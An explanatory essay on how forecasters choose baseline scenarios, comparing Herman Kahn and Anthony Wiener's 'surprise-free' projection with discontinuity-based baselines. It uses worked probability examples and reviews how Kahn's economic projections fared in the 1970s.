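# Surprise-free projection and discontinuity as baselines in technological scenario writing

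## What is a baseline scenario, and what counts as a discontinuity?

A baseline scenario is the account of the future that a writer treats as the central case and from which the writer's other scenarios depart. Anyone who writes about future technology at length ends up with one, even if they don't state it, because an alternative has to be an alternative to something. Choosing a baseline is difficult because most trends continue for a while after someone notices them, but some of the most important events in the history of technology were breaks in a trend. A writer can therefore use continuity as the baseline and treat breaks as variations, or do the reverse.

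Writers have used both surprise-free projections and discontinuities as baselines. In 1967 the American physicist and strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a book about the next thirty-three years. Its central case was a "surprise-free" projection, which continued existing trends and left out shocks. In 2025 a small group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, whose central case is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI.

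Kahn made his name at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the American military, where he studied how a nuclear war might start and what would follow. In 1961 he and two others founded the Hudson Institute, a think tank north of New York City, where he studied the future more generally. In a review of Kahn's forecasts written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2017) notes that some people call Kahn a "father of scenario analysis". His contemporaries were also discussing which future to treat as the default. In 1967 *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, devoted an issue to the future, titled *Toward the Year 2000*. Its record of the first working session included an item headed "Baselines for the Future", followed by one headed "Alternative Futures", and the issue also contained an essay by Kahn and Wiener.

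### Forecasts, projections and scenarios

A forecast is a statement about what will happen, preferably with a probability. A projection is the result of a calculation from given starting values and assumptions. "If electricity use grows by 7 percent a year, it will double in about ten years" is a projection, and it stays true even if electricity use falls. It becomes a forecast only when someone adds that use will grow by 7 percent a year. The crudest kind of projection is a naive projection, which extends a past growth rate without adjusting for theory or other evidence.

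A scenario is a connected account of how a future could come about, which the writer need not offer as a prediction. Glenn (2006), in *Global Scenarios and Implications for Constructing Future Livestock Scenarios*, credits Kahn with bringing the word into planning at RAND in the 1950s. He defines a scenario strictly, as a story that connects the present to some future condition through plausible links of cause and effect and includes the decisions and events along the way. He objects to a United Nations environment report that counted tables and figures from computer models as "quantitative scenarios". He argues that these are projections because they contain no story, though a scenario writer can use them as raw material or to check that the story's numbers agree with each other.

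Many people in the field use the word "scenario" more loosely. *Global Discontinuity* (2023), a paper on scenarios of the world's environment and society, allows a scenario to consist of words, numbers or both, if it is plausible and consistent. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol (2018) repeats a complaint from 1991 that few techniques in futures studies had caused as much confusion as scenarios, and finds that scholars still make the same complaint.

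How likely the writer thinks a scenario is matters for a baseline. Hughes writes in a review of the scenario literature that one of the most common ways to sort scenarios is by their relation to what may actually happen, with some offered as probable and others as merely possible. Glenn's example from the far end of this range is the scenario of a third world war. Such scenarios aren't considered failed forecasts when no war happens, because people wrote them hoping to be wrong. Working out how a war could begin also shows where someone could step in and prevent it.

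### What a writer may mean by "the baseline"

In a recorded lecture, *Herman Kahn: The Year 2000*, Kahn said that anybody who talks about the year 2000 has an obligation to explain why. The same applies to anybody who picks a baseline, because different uses call for different baselines. A company deciding how many power stations to build needs a demand figure it can plan around. An economist who wants to know what a carbon tax would do needs a description of the world without the tax, to compare with the world that has it. That description can be useful even if everyone expects the tax to pass.

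Baselines also persuade readers, sometimes without the writer intending it. Glenn warns that readers may accept a scenario writer's assumptions about cause and effect without noticing. People who took no part in the work may treat a set of scenarios as the official list of possible futures. The central case presumably carries the most authority. Glenn reports that futurists criticised Kahn's surprise-free case because readers would take it for a prediction and act on it, which might make it come true. Some futurists responded by writing sets of four scenarios with no business-as-usual case.

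Much of the argument about baselines arises because people use the word differently. A writer may mean the single most likely path, the median path, the path on which no new causes appear, or the path the audience already expects, and these can be four different futures.

The most likely single future can still be unlikely to happen. Suppose ten things could each go wrong over the next thirty years, independently and with a probability of 10 percent. The future in which none of them does has a probability of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. Any particular future in which exactly one goes wrong, such as only the third on the list, has a probability of about 4 percent. The future in which nothing goes wrong is therefore nine times as likely as the next most likely future, but there is still a 65 percent chance that at least one thing goes wrong. With thirty such hazards, the probability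 that nothing goes wrong falls to about 4 percent, though that future is still nine times as likely as the next most likely one.

This arithmetic shows that a path can be more likely than any other single path and still be less likely than all the others combined. That helps reconcile the view that continuity is the most likely future with *Global Discontinuity*, which calls it "arguably the least plausible" of all. Kahn seems to have seen this. By Glenn's account, he said that the biggest surprise of all would be for the surprise-free scenario to come true. The calculation depends on each hazard being individually unlikely. If one of them has a probability above a half, the most likely single path includes that break.

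Suppose a forecaster gives a technology a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 12 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030, and 46 percent later or never. If no later year reaches 20 percent by itself, the modal forecast, meaning the single most likely year, is 2027. The median is the point with half the probability on each side. Adding the years in order gives 20, 32, 44 and 54 percent, so the median is 2030, the year the total passes 50.

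The forecaster can therefore consistently say that 2027 is the most likely year and that there is an 80 percent chance the technology will not arrive then. A story set in the modal year has the technology arriving three years earlier than one set in the median year, and readers who mistake the mode for the median will think the forecaster expects it sooner than they really do. The mode also depends on how the calendar is divided. Grouping 2028 to 2030 into one period gives that period a 34 percent probability, more than that of 2027, but leaves the median unchanged. However, a median applies to only one quantity at a time, so a writer can build a story around a median date, but the story as a whole is not a median.

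A path with no new causes is different because it has no probability attached. It describes what the forces already at work would produce if left alone, and its usefulness depends on how much inertia those forces have. Munn (1987), in *Environmental Prospects for the Next Century*, judged some trends practically irreversible for a couple of decades. Even if the world stopped increasing its greenhouse gas emissions, he wrote, concentrations in the air would take at least 25 years to level off. He also cited a projection that the world's population would double from 4 billion by 2025, and it did reach roughly 8 billion. Technologies have less inertia than population, which is close to an ideal case because many of the next generation's parents are already alive.

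A scenario that introduces no new causes may still have to include a discontinuity. Munn points out that complex systems usually contain positive feedbacks, in which a change brings about more of the same change, and that some of these can eventually produce a break.

The remaining option is to use the path the audience already expects as the baseline. The Aspen Global Change Institute's *Anticipating Global Change Surprises*, the record of a workshop on environmental change, notes that surprise depends on expectations, which groups hold as well as individuals. Experts may share one range of expectations and policymakers another, so a baseline that is familiar to one audience can surprise another. Starting from what readers believe keeps them reading, but conventional opinion may lag behind the evidence. Glenn says that every serious futurist he knew predicted the fall of the Soviet Union,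 and that such ideas were usually cut from manuscripts or laughed at. That record would be more impressive if he had also counted the collapses that futurists predicted but that never happened.

What counts as an error depends on which of these a writer means. One missed date is weak evidence against a modal forecast that was given a 20 percent chance. Medians that keep falling on the same side of the actual outcome are evidence of bias. A projection that assumes no new causes is not logically refuted when a new cause appears, though it may then be a poor guide for deciding what power stations to build.

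### Events, jumps and changes in growth

A discontinuity is a departure from an established trend, either a sudden jump in level or a lasting change in the rate of growth. A dramatic event such as a strike or an epidemic does not count if the quantity it disturbs returns within a year or two to where it would have been anyway. *Global Discontinuity* similarly uses the word only for significant shifts in how a system is built and behaves, not for passing disturbances. Hendry (2011), in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, makes a related distinction between unexpected outliers, which are single unusual results, and unanticipated shifts in a whole distribution, which change the odds for all later results.

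To see how the cases differ, suppose a quantity starts at 100 and grows by 2 percent a year, and something happens to it in the first year.

| What happens | Year 1 | Year 10 | Year 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102 | 122 | 200 |
| Sudden event: a 10 percent rise, gone by year 3 | 112 | 122 | 200 |
| Jump in level: a 10 percent rise that stays | 112 | 134 | 220 |
| Change in growth: 4 percent a year from now on | 104 | 148 | 395 |

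At the end of the first year, the figures for the passing event and the lasting jump are identical, and the change in growth is hardly visible. By year 35, the event has left no trace, the jump is worth about five years of ordinary growth, and the change in growth has nearly doubled the result. The break that matters most in the long run looks most like noise at the beginning, so a discontinuity is hard to recognise as it happens.

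The physicist Harvey Brooks classified types of surprise in a chapter of Clark and Munn's *Sustainable Development of the Biosphere* (1986). The reference page *Surprise* lists his categories as unexpected discrete events, sharp breaks in long-term trends, and the sudden emergence of new information into political consciousness. The discrete events match the sudden events in the table. The sharp breaks include both jumps and changes in growth, which seem worth separating for technology because their consequences differ so much.

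Unlike the other kinds of discontinuity, new information reaching politics may involve no change in the underlying trend. The Aspen Global Change Institute describes a similar case in science, where mistaken assumptions about extreme ozone readings delayed the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, so the hole already existed when the news of it came as a shock.

Steady exponential growth, the case people most often get wrong, is not a discontinuity, however dramatic its results. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years. It rises 32-fold in ten years and about a thousandfold in twenty, so a calculation that once cost a million dollars then costs about a thousand. Whole industries may appear or vanish as a result. But the growth rate stays at about 41 percent a year, and the line is straight on a logarithmic graph, where equal distances stand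 for equal multiples. There would be a discontinuity if the doubling time fell to one year or rose to four, or if progress stopped. A future in which growth levels off therefore departs from an established exponential trend, even if it looks dull.

Exponential trends do not last forever. Munn observes that large computer models often produce smooth curves, including exponentials, which are unlikely to match the real behaviour of complex systems except over short periods. The straight line on the logarithmic graph is therefore a reason to expect the trend to continue for some time, but it is a weaker reason the further ahead one projects.

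Surprise and discontinuity can thus occur separately. The Aspen workshop defined surprise as a condition in which perceived reality departs qualitatively from expectations, so a discontinuity that people expect is not a surprise. When Senator Bill Bradley asked a panel of climate scientists what kind of surprises they had in mind, they first replied that nobody can know a surprise in advance, then named several, including sudden reversals of ocean currents and the melting of permafrost. Conversely, perfectly regular exponential growth will surprise anyone who expected linear growth. A "surprise-free" future is therefore free of surprises only for people with particular expectations, in Kahn's case those of a reader in the late 1960s.

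## How and why did Herman Kahn build a surprise-free projection?

Kahn and Wiener defined the surprise-free projection in their 1967 essay in Daedalus. They extended tendencies that were already visible and kept the extensions that agreed with the long-term trends of Western society and with "our current expectations". They wanted the result to seem "less surprising than any other specific possibility".

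They hoped to avoid two opposite mistakes. They thought that scientists, engineers and managers who work with new technology often overestimate its effects on society, while people with a background in history and culture count too much on things staying as they are. In a lecture at Tufts University, recorded in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Public Affairs; Herman Kahn*, Kahn said that he looked thirty-three years ahead because this distance suits problems such as the development of poor countries, on which it is hard to achieve much in ten years.

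### From trends to a standard world

Kahn and Wiener started with the multifold trend, a list of thirteen linked tendencies, most of which they traced back hundreds of years. Cultures become more "sensate", the sociologist Pitirim Sorokin's term for worldly, empirical and secular cultures. Elites become more middle-class, bureaucratic, meritocratic and democratic. Scientific and technical knowledge accumulates, and research and innovation become permanent institutions. Industry spreads around the world, affluence and leisure increase, the population grows, people move to cities, literacy and education improve, and farming, mining and other primary occupations matter less. The remaining three are a growing capability for mass destruction, a faster pace of change, and the spread of all these trends to more of the world.

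The list included faster change, so the surprise-free world of 2000 would look different from 1967. Kahn and Wiener added a hundred areas in which they thought innovation would "almost certainly occur", including home computers, pocket telephones, television direct from satellites, nuclear explosives for mining, and human hibernation. They wrote that each could reasonably count as a revolution or a breakthrough.

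Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that a panel of eight experts later judged about 45 percent of the hundred forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind them. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he concedes that many of the items are vague and that nobody asked other experts at the time to judge the same list. In the worst-rated forecasts, Kahn and Wiener expected too much. Human hibernation never arrived, and nuclear explosives never came into general use for excavation. The panel did not score inventions missing from the list, so this was the only kind of error it could find.

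Kahn expected the multifold trend to last another thirty years mainly because it had already lasted so long. He admitted at Tufts that it had ebbs and flows, which he ignored from his "lofty position", but added that "if you're caught in one you'll notice it." In Daedalus, he and Wiener counted the Puritan era, Stalinism and Hitlerism among the currents that had run against the sensate trend without ending it. A trend that continues despite such reversals may well be real, but it is little help in predicting what any particular decade will be like. They also called it an open question whether the sensate trend would continue for another thirty-three years, although they had just described all thirteen elements of the multifold trend as very likely to do so.

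Kahn and Wiener next divided the century into thirds, listed the main events of each, and asked what a surprise-free projection might have looked like in 1900. It would have shown the West dominating the world, with Britain and France losing ground to Germany, the United States, Russia and Japan. It would also have shown parliamentary government widely accepted, Christianity on the rise, and almost everyone in the West confident of progress. The next thirty-three years brought the First World War, the fall of five dynasties, the Russian Revolution, the Great Depression and fascism. The period from 1933 to 1966 brought the Second World War, mass murder on an extraordinary scale, decolonisation, the Cold War and a Chinese atomic bomb. They thought that nobody speculating in 1900 or 1933 would have predicted most of this.

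The exercise casts more doubt on the multifold trend than they seem to have noticed. They drew up their list in the 1960s, when they could see which trends had lasted. An analyst in 1900 listing tendencies several centuries old would surely have included the expansion of European rule, and by 1966 most of the European empires were gone. A trend's age is some evidence that it will continue, but a list of old trends looks more durable than it should if its makers knew which had survived.

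Where figures existed, Kahn and Wiener made statistical baselines for population, literacy, energy, military strength and gross national product (GNP), roughly the value of everything a country's residents produce in a year. They put US GNP at about $692 billion in 1965. Their range for 2000 ran from under $1,500 billion to nearly $4,000 billion in constant dollars, which implies average growth of about 2 to 5 percent a year. Their best estimate was close to the top. The range may have been too narrow, since Shlyakhter and Kammen note in *Estimating the Range of Uncertainty in Future Development* that researchers tend to underestimate the uncertainty in their results.

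Kahn and Wiener were optimistic about growth because they believed that almost all governments, capitalist and Communist, were coming to understand how to keep an economy stable and growing. They wrote that they would have been less optimistic if the years after 1945 had seen the same violent swings as the years between the wars. So although their projection appeared to rest on centuries of history, it relied on a roughly twenty-year-old belief about economic policy, which the 1970s would test.

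A surprise-free projection differs from a naive one because it uses evidence and theory in this way. Kahn and Wiener gave the example of world population in 2000. The naive projection was 7.2 billion and the surprise-free projection was 6.4 billion, presumably because they expected population growth to slow in most countries. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the adjustment removed nearly three-quarters of the naive projection's error. This was a success, though population is one of the easiest things to project.

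A naive projection can also lead to an impossible result. Research spending is part of GNP and so can't exceed it, but it eventually would if it always grew faster than GNP. *The Year 2000* includes a chart on how naive extrapolation fails in this case.

Kahn and Wiener used these materials to build the standard world, their "least improbable" future. Over 90 percent of its people live in countries where incomes have risen above $50 to $200 a head, the range that they said held in every large society until two or three centuries earlier. The United States, Japan and much of Western Europe have become "postindustrial", with incomes about fifty times the preindustrial level. Roughly half of all Americans live in three enormous urban regions that Kahn and Wiener named Boswash, Chipitts and Sansan. Foreign trade moves freely across the seas and the major economies keep growing.

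Kahn and Wiener described their list of developments for the last third of the century as surprise-free except for the possible emergence of a postindustrial society. They allowed this break in the way people live because existing trends led up to it, without any new cause. In their account, incomes rise until people care less about work and efficiency, and more and more jobs are in government, the professions and non-profit groups, so business firms stop being the main source of innovation.

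### Why use a future that probably won't happen?

Kahn and Wiener did not expect history to follow the standard world. They wrote that it would be very surprising if any thirty-three-year period passed without many political and technological surprises. They used the projection anyway, mostly for practical reasons.

They argued in Daedalus that the curve of probabilities often seems very flat over long periods, meaning that no course of events looks more likely than another. An analyst who insists on having a good reason to pick one is like Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old philosophical puzzle that starves between two equal heaps of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. To proceed, the analyst has to choose almost arbitrarily and "to some extent" make the predictions up. The surprise-free future is the natural choice because it is the most salient candidate.

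This gives the projection less support than it may seem to. If the curve is nearly flat, its highest point is only slightly higher than many others, so the standard world deserves hardly more attention than dozens of rivals. Its advantage is that writer and reader can both find it easily.

In the next essay of the same issue, the political scientist Fred Charles Iklé used the same donkey as a warning. He called a forecast a "Buridan's-ass prediction" if its main value was in ending indecision. He thought tossing a coin would often do as well, and people who toss a coin don't pretend that the result is a forecast. But people tend to play down evidence against a choice they have made, so a prediction picked almost arbitrarily can come to seem probable. Iklé also thought that predictions meant to guide action should compare the consequences of the different things people could do, rather than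 try to describe the world of 2000. The standard world is little help with this because it stays the same whatever its reader decides.

Kahn and Wiener's other reason is stronger. They suggested that a sceptical reader could use the projection chiefly as "a norm for comparison and disagreement". For example, the Hudson Institute's *Alternative 1975-1985 Political and Strategic Environments for Military Planners* (1969), a report for the US Air Force, projected that China's GNP would rise from $87 billion in 1967 to about $170 billion in 1980, with a range from $128 billion to $200 billion. The top of that range requires growth of about 6.6 percent a year. A reader who expected 10 percent could work out that China's GNP would reach about $300 billion, 50 percent above the highest estimate. The two sides would then know how far apart they were and could argue about what would have to change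 in China. Without a written baseline, someone who says that China will do well may not actually disagree with someone who says that it will stay poor.

In a text on forecasting methods, the Hudson Institute also claims that journalists and social commentators using simple extrapolations have in many cases predicted better than very skilled scientists and engineers. This claim about accuracy would be a stronger argument than convenience if it came with a count, but "many cases" could describe a method that does better a third of the time.

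### What the projection ruled out

A China growing at 10 percent a year was on Kahn and Wiener's list of things that the projection excluded. To be exact, they ruled out major changes in the "old" nations, about 55 countries with a fairly continuous existence since the First World War, from causes such as these:

- invasion, war, civil strife and revolution
- famine, epidemics, natural disaster and despotism
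- depression or economic stagnation
- cheap doomsday machines and nuclear "six-gun" weapons
- a resurgence of Communism or a revival of fascism, together with a split between races or between rich and poor countries
- an economically dynamic China, or a politically dynamic United States, Soviet Union, Japan or Brazil
- the growth of the United Nations or of other international organisations
- new religious philosophies, other mass movements, and the upsetting psychological effects of new techniques and ideas

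Some of these would be good news, so "surprise-free" did not simply mean that nothing goes wrong. According to official figures, China's economy did grow by close to 10 percent a year for about three decades from the late 1970s, and the resulting rise in living standards was one of the largest in history. The projection also allowed for trouble elsewhere, since Kahn and Wiener expected "much turmoil" in the roughly eighty "new" nations, most of them former colonies.

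The list fits awkwardly with the multifold trend in places. The trend includes a growing capability for mass destruction, while the projection excludes any war that would use it on the old nations. Both can be true, because countries can accumulate weapons for decades without firing them. But the longer the weapons accumulate, the more the projection depends on good luck or good management.

For technology, the most important exclusion is that of upsetting effects. Kahn and Wiener expected a hundred important innovations and assumed that none would badly disturb the richer countries. They had some evidence for this, having observed that relativity, quantum mechanics and Freud overturned the Victorian picture of the world with strikingly little disruption. But those were theories, and most people could go on living as before without accepting or even understanding them. The atomic bomb, which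 came out of the same physics, is a less reassuring precedent.

Leaving out particular breakthroughs is easier to defend. According to Time's *The Futurists* (1966), forecasters conceded that nobody can predict the timing or nature of a basic breakthrough such as splitting the atom. A writer whose baseline includes one in 1983 has no good reason to choose that year over 1991. However, leaving out every break because its date is unknown produces a smoother future than anyone, including the writer, believes in.

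### The odds over thirty-three years

Suppose that an event big enough to break the main trends has a 3 percent chance of happening in any year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through one year without such an event is 97 percent. Over three years it is about 91 percent (0.97³), and over thirty-three years it is about 37 percent (0.97³³), having fallen below half in the twenty-third year. Assuming continuity is therefore quite safe for a three-year budget but probably wrong for a thirty-three-year projection.

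As in the earlier example of ten hazards, the unbroken path is still the best single guess. It is about thirty-two times as likely as a future whose only break comes in, say, the tenth year.

Kahn understood this kind of compounding. The host who introduced him at Tufts credited him with arguing that even a 1 in 50 risk of nuclear war each year would add up to about 50 percent by 2000.

Three percent is only an illustration, and history suggests that it is too low for political events. Knorr and Morgenstern (1968), in *Political Conjecture in Military Planning*, a study for the US Navy, divided the years from 1907 to 1967 into four fifteen-year periods and listed several major events in each that nobody had predicted at its start. If the chance of a break were 3 percent a year, a fifteen-year period would contain at least one break 37 percent of the time, and all four periods would do so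 less than 2 percent of the time. Knorr and Morgenstern chose their events with hindsight, and some, such as the split between the Soviet Union and China, need not have disturbed economic growth, so their table does not give a rate for every trend. But if the right figure is 10 percent a year, the chance of going thirty-three years without a break is only about 3 percent.

Knorr and Morgenstern concluded that the most plausible of a set of futures has "an excellent chance of proving wrong". They advised military planners not to rely mainly on either that future or the worst case. They wanted some insurance against the worst case, as long as the armed forces could still cope with the other futures, including the most plausible one.

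Revising the baseline often also helps a great deal. If the chance of a break is 3 percent a year, a planner who makes eleven successive three-year projections should expect about one to fail. The break will still surprise the planner, but the next projection will start from the new situation within three years. The Hudson Institute partly did this in its Air Force report by moving the starting year from 1965 to 1967 and updating the figures. Updating helps less if a country has already spent money on a dam or a fleet designed for the old projection.

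### Did the variations explore enough?

If the baseline is probably wrong, the alternatives presented with it matter a lot. Kahn and Wiener offered eight canonical variations in three families.

| Family | General character | Variations |
|---|---|---|
| More integrated | Fairly peaceful and prosperous, with arms control and much consultation between nations | Oriented to stability; oriented to development |
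| More inward-looking | Almost as peaceful and prosperous, with little arms control or coordination | Communist movement eroded; democratic morale eroded and Communism somewhat dynamic; dynamic Europe or Japan |
| Greater disarray | Fairly troubled and violent, but without a large central war | Communist movement eroded; Communism dynamic and democratic morale somewhat eroded; dynamic Europe or Japan |

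A critic could object that these worlds are too much like the standard world to explore anything. Kahn and Wiener wrote in Daedalus that the variations stayed "within or fairly close to" the surprise-free projections, and their economic assumptions support the objection. They assumed that the ten major powers would develop more or less along the lines of the same chart in the standard world and all eight variations, with sustained growth and no prolonged stagnation. They agreed that it would be reasonable to expect an integrated world to grow faster than one in disarray, but they did not vary growth because the difference was not inevitable. They also did not define any of the variations by faster or slower technical progress.

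Holding growth fixed is defensible because it isolates the effects of a political change, such as a divided Communist movement. If the economy changed too, a reader couldn't tell which change caused the difference between two worlds. But politics and economics affect each other, and a depression is one of the most likely ways for a peaceful world to become a troubled one. Kahn and Wiener knew that the worlds were artificial. They wrote that only a "Procrustean theory" would try to fit even the next ten to fifteen years to one such theme, and that the themes would probably alternate or compete.

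The variations did better on politics. Two of the eight had an eroded Communist movement, which at least matched the direction of events by 1991. But Kahn and Wiener did not consider that the countries Communism governed might disappear. They assumed few and minor changes to the borders of the old nations, and their economic table for 2000 still included the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia.

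*The Year 2000* considers futures outside the baseline in other chapters. One covers possible nuclear wars, and another, "Other Twenty-First Century Nightmares", includes a major depression and a stagnating world economy. But depression and stagnation get about five pages in total, while the chapter of surprise-free economic projections has sixty-seven. A reader would naturally conclude that stagnation was a remote possibility, although Kahn and Wiener had excluded it from the baseline by definition and had never shown it to be unlikely.

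In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Önkal and Aven want scenario planning to make its users expect surprises. Kahn and Wiener could have moved toward this and kept their baseline by giving one of the eight variations a different growth chart.

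## Why did the surprise-free projection miss the 1970s?

In October 1973, during Israel's war with Egypt and Syria, Arab governments cut their oil production and stopped selling oil to the United States. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months, then almost tripled in 1979 and 1980, after the Iranian revolution. Both times, the United States and many other rich countries had stagflation, which is high inflation with weak or falling output and rising unemployment.

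Kahn and Wiener ruled out economic stagnation by definition, so the 1970s could not strictly refute their projection. But they also made claims about growth, economic policy and raw materials that can be checked against what happened.

### What Kahn and Wiener expected

In their Daedalus essay, Kahn and Wiener supported their confidence in economic policy by quoting Milton Friedman, a well-known critic of government intervention, as saying that everyone was now a Keynesian. Keynesians, followers of the economist John Maynard Keynes, hold that governments can use taxes and spending to prevent slumps. Kahn and Wiener also expected rich countries to depend less on cheap or convenient raw materials as farming and mining shrank relative to the rest of the economy. They explicitly contrasted this with a future of desperate shortages.

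US GNP in 2000 was about half of Kahn and Wiener's best estimate of nearly $4,000 billion in 1965 dollars. Barsky and Kilian (2002), in *Do We Really Know that Oil Caused the Great Stagflation?*, use national accounts data to tabulate the growth of US gross domestic product (GDP), which is nearly the same as GNP, in every boom and recession from 1960 to 2001. Chaining these growth rates from mid-1965 to mid-2000 multiplies output by almost three, which gives about $2,050 billion. That is about $7,300 per person, while Kahn and Wiener thought more than $15,000 was possible.

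Kahn and Wiener's best estimate was already higher than past growth justified, so the oil shocks don't explain all of the difference. The estimate required US growth of about 5 percent a year, but Klein (1980) put average growth from the end of the Second World War to the end of the 1960s at just under 4 percent.

| Path from $692 billion in 1965 | Growth per year | Output in 2000 (1965 dollars) |
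|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Kahn and Wiener's range | about 2.2% | just under $1,500 billion |
| Actual | about 3.1% | about $2,050 billion |
| Post-war average continues | 3.9% | about $2,640 billion |
| Boom of the 1960s continues | 4.6% | about $3,390 billion |
| Kahn and Wiener's best estimate | about 5% | close to $4,000 billion |

The best estimate was about $1,950 billion too high, and roughly 70 percent of this error came from expecting growth to exceed the post-war average. The recessions explain much less. Blinder and Rudd (2008), in *The Supply-Shock Explanation of the Great Stagflation Revisited*, calculate that the United States lost nearly 8 percent of its output, relative to trend, between late 1973 and early 1975. If it never recovered any of this, and permanently lost another 8 percent in the recessions of the early 1980s, the two losses would take about $400 billion off the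 post-war trend by 2000, or a fifth of the error. The remaining tenth comes from slower growth in other years. The exact split depends on the order in which one counts the causes, but a naive projection of the post-war average would have done much better than the surprise-free one.

The reverse happened with population, where Kahn and Wiener's adjustments removed most of the naive projection's error. Kahn described the choice of a baseline in a text on forecasting methods published by the Hudson Institute. If a country has grown by 2 percent a year for a long time and by 6 percent for the past ten years, an analyst can extend either rate or an average of the two, depending on what seems to have caused the change. Kahn conceded that "it is usually possible to rationalize the choice of a baseline", though he thought the rationalisation often proved right. In 1967 the recent boom looked like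 the result of a permanent improvement in policy, so it must have seemed reasonable to project even faster growth.

### A belle époque after the embargo

Kahn's projection after the embargo is a better test of his method, because by then he knew about the shock. In September 1974 he and his Hudson colleague Leon Martel wrote a new standard world, *Hudson Standard World #1*, for the Institute's programme on the business environment. They described it as a "surprise-free, largely business-as-usual projection" (Kahn and Martel, 1974). They expected world growth from 1975 to 1985 to be the fastest in history, perhaps 6 percent a year, compared with 5 percent between 1950 and 1970. They called this decade a belle époque, after the prosperous years before the First World War, but noted that the original only got its name afterwards, was interrupted by a major depression and was ended by a world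 war.

Kahn and Martel described the embargo as "a shattering experience of broken expectations" and warned that 900 million people in poor countries without oil might suffer severely from high prices for fuel, fertiliser and food. They also expected inflation and monetary trouble. But they thought rapid growth would continue despite these problems.

In a footnote, Kahn and Martel reported that the Hudson Institute had put the odds against a deep world depression in the 1970s at 5 to 1 before the 1973 war, 3 to 1 in early 1974, and 2 to 1 when they wrote. Its estimated probability of a depression had thus risen from about 17 percent to 25 percent and then to 33 percent. Kahn and Martel could still project 6 percent growth because their projection applied only to a world without a depression. They left the depression to a separate paper, *Hudson Standard World #2*. Under the heading "Some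 Important Surprises and Turning Points", they wrote only that they would discuss these matters in later papers.

This is consistent, but it could easily mislead a reader. Suppose growth would average 6 percent a year without a depression and 2 percent with one. Weighted two-thirds and one-third, these average about 4.7 percent. A company that planned for 6 percent would therefore be planning for more growth than the forecasters expected on average. Still, the footnote was an improvement on *The Year 2000*, because a reader who saw it would know how likely the baseline was to fail in this way.

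| Subject | Kahn and Martel's expectation in 1974 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World growth, 1975–1985 | Perhaps 6% a year | A little over 3% a year |
| Deep world depression in the 1970s | One chance in three | A severe recession, but no depression |
| Jobs in rich countries | Great labour shortages | US unemployment of almost 9% in 1975 and above 10% in 1982 |
| Raw materials | A surplus by 1985 or sooner | A second oil shock in 1979–80, then a collapse in the oil price in 1986 |

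Kahn and Martel expected a world economy of about $10 trillion in 1985, measured in 1974 dollars. Growth of a little over 3 percent a year from the same starting point gives only about $7 trillion. According to Barsky and Kilian's figures, US inflation averaged 2.6 percent a year in the boom of the 1960s, 7 percent between early 1975 and early 1980, and about 9 percent over the following year.

The odds given for a depression held up better than the projected growth rate. Hudson put the probability of a depression at 33 percent and none occurred, although a single outcome can't show whether that probability was right. But Kahn and Martel gave no odds for the decade of slow growth and high inflation that did occur. They mentioned only that an extended recession was possible.

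Kahn also had a reason to want an optimistic baseline. The copy of Kahn and Martel's memorandum in the files of Richard Cheney, then an aide to President Ford, has a Hudson fundraising proposal from October 1974 attached. Hudson was seeking money for studies and conferences that would move public debate "from resigned pessimism to reasoned optimism". The proposal attributes the world's current problems largely to "the growing pains of success" and summarizes the main study's likely conclusions. This suggests that the baseline was meant to persuade as well as to inform. It doesn't necessarily mean that Hudson had decided the answer in advance, since it had been working on the subject for some time.

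### How Kahn revised his view

Kahn's next book, *The Next 200 Years* (1976), was partly a reply to the limits-to-growth school, which held that pollution and resource shortages would soon check economic growth. *Limits to the Growth Debate*, published in *Resources*, describes the book as inspired as much by antagonism to that school as by faith in technology. Kahn summarised the book's argument in *Introduction to World Economic Development*, written for his 1979 book. He thought the earth could support ten times as many people and an economy one or two hundred times as large. He expected both to level off well before that, with population at two or three times its size at the time and output at perhaps twenty or thirty times.

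The 1970s hardly affect Kahn's two-hundred-year forecast, which could still prove right even though his ten-year forecast failed badly. Growing 25-fold in two hundred years takes only about 1.6 percent a year. If the world economy grows by 3.2 percent a year for a decade instead of 6 percent, it ends up about a quarter smaller, and at 1.6 percent a year it needs about seventeen more years to make up the difference.

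By 1979 Kahn had given up the ten-year forecast. In *World Economic Development* he dated the recent belle époque to 1948–1973 and called the period that followed an era of malaise. In the book's introduction, republished by the Hudson Institute, he still stood by the forecast for the next two hundred years, "barring (an essential caveat) bad luck or bad management". Kahn and Martel had attached almost the same condition to their projection in 1974. This caveat can excuse nearly any failure, since people usually have someone to blame when an economy does badly. Kahn did not give odds for bad management, which a reader would need to judge the forecast.

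In *The Coming Boom* (1982), Kahn again forecast strong growth, this time for the United States. A review in The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that one of the boom's main components would be the creation of "a more positive view of the future". The boom did come, with US output growing by about 4 percent a year from the end of 1982 to the middle of 1990, but this was roughly a return to the post-war average and slower than the 5 percent he had projected in 1967.

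Klein instead lowered the baseline. By 1980 Klein was using a large statistical model of the US economy, and its baseline had growth near 3 percent, with higher inflation and unemployment than before. Growth from 1980 to 2000 averaged about 2.9 percent. Comparing this forecast with Kahn and Martel's is not entirely fair, because Klein had six more years of data. But it shows that a baseline that continues existing trends can work well after a break if the forecaster accepts that the trend has changed.

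### Did the break come from outside the trend?

Whether the 1970s count against the surprise-free method depends partly on what caused stagflation. If a political decision in the Middle East caused it, it came from outside the trends Kahn and Wiener were projecting. If governments caused it by mismanaging their economies, it came from within those trends, because Kahn and Wiener expected steady growth largely on the grounds that governments had learned to avoid such mismanagement.

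Stagflation was puzzling because inflation and unemployment had usually moved in opposite directions. Changes in spending tend to move output and inflation in the same direction, so they don't easily explain why output falls while inflation rises. A supply shock can explain it, because firms produce less and charge more when an important input becomes scarce.

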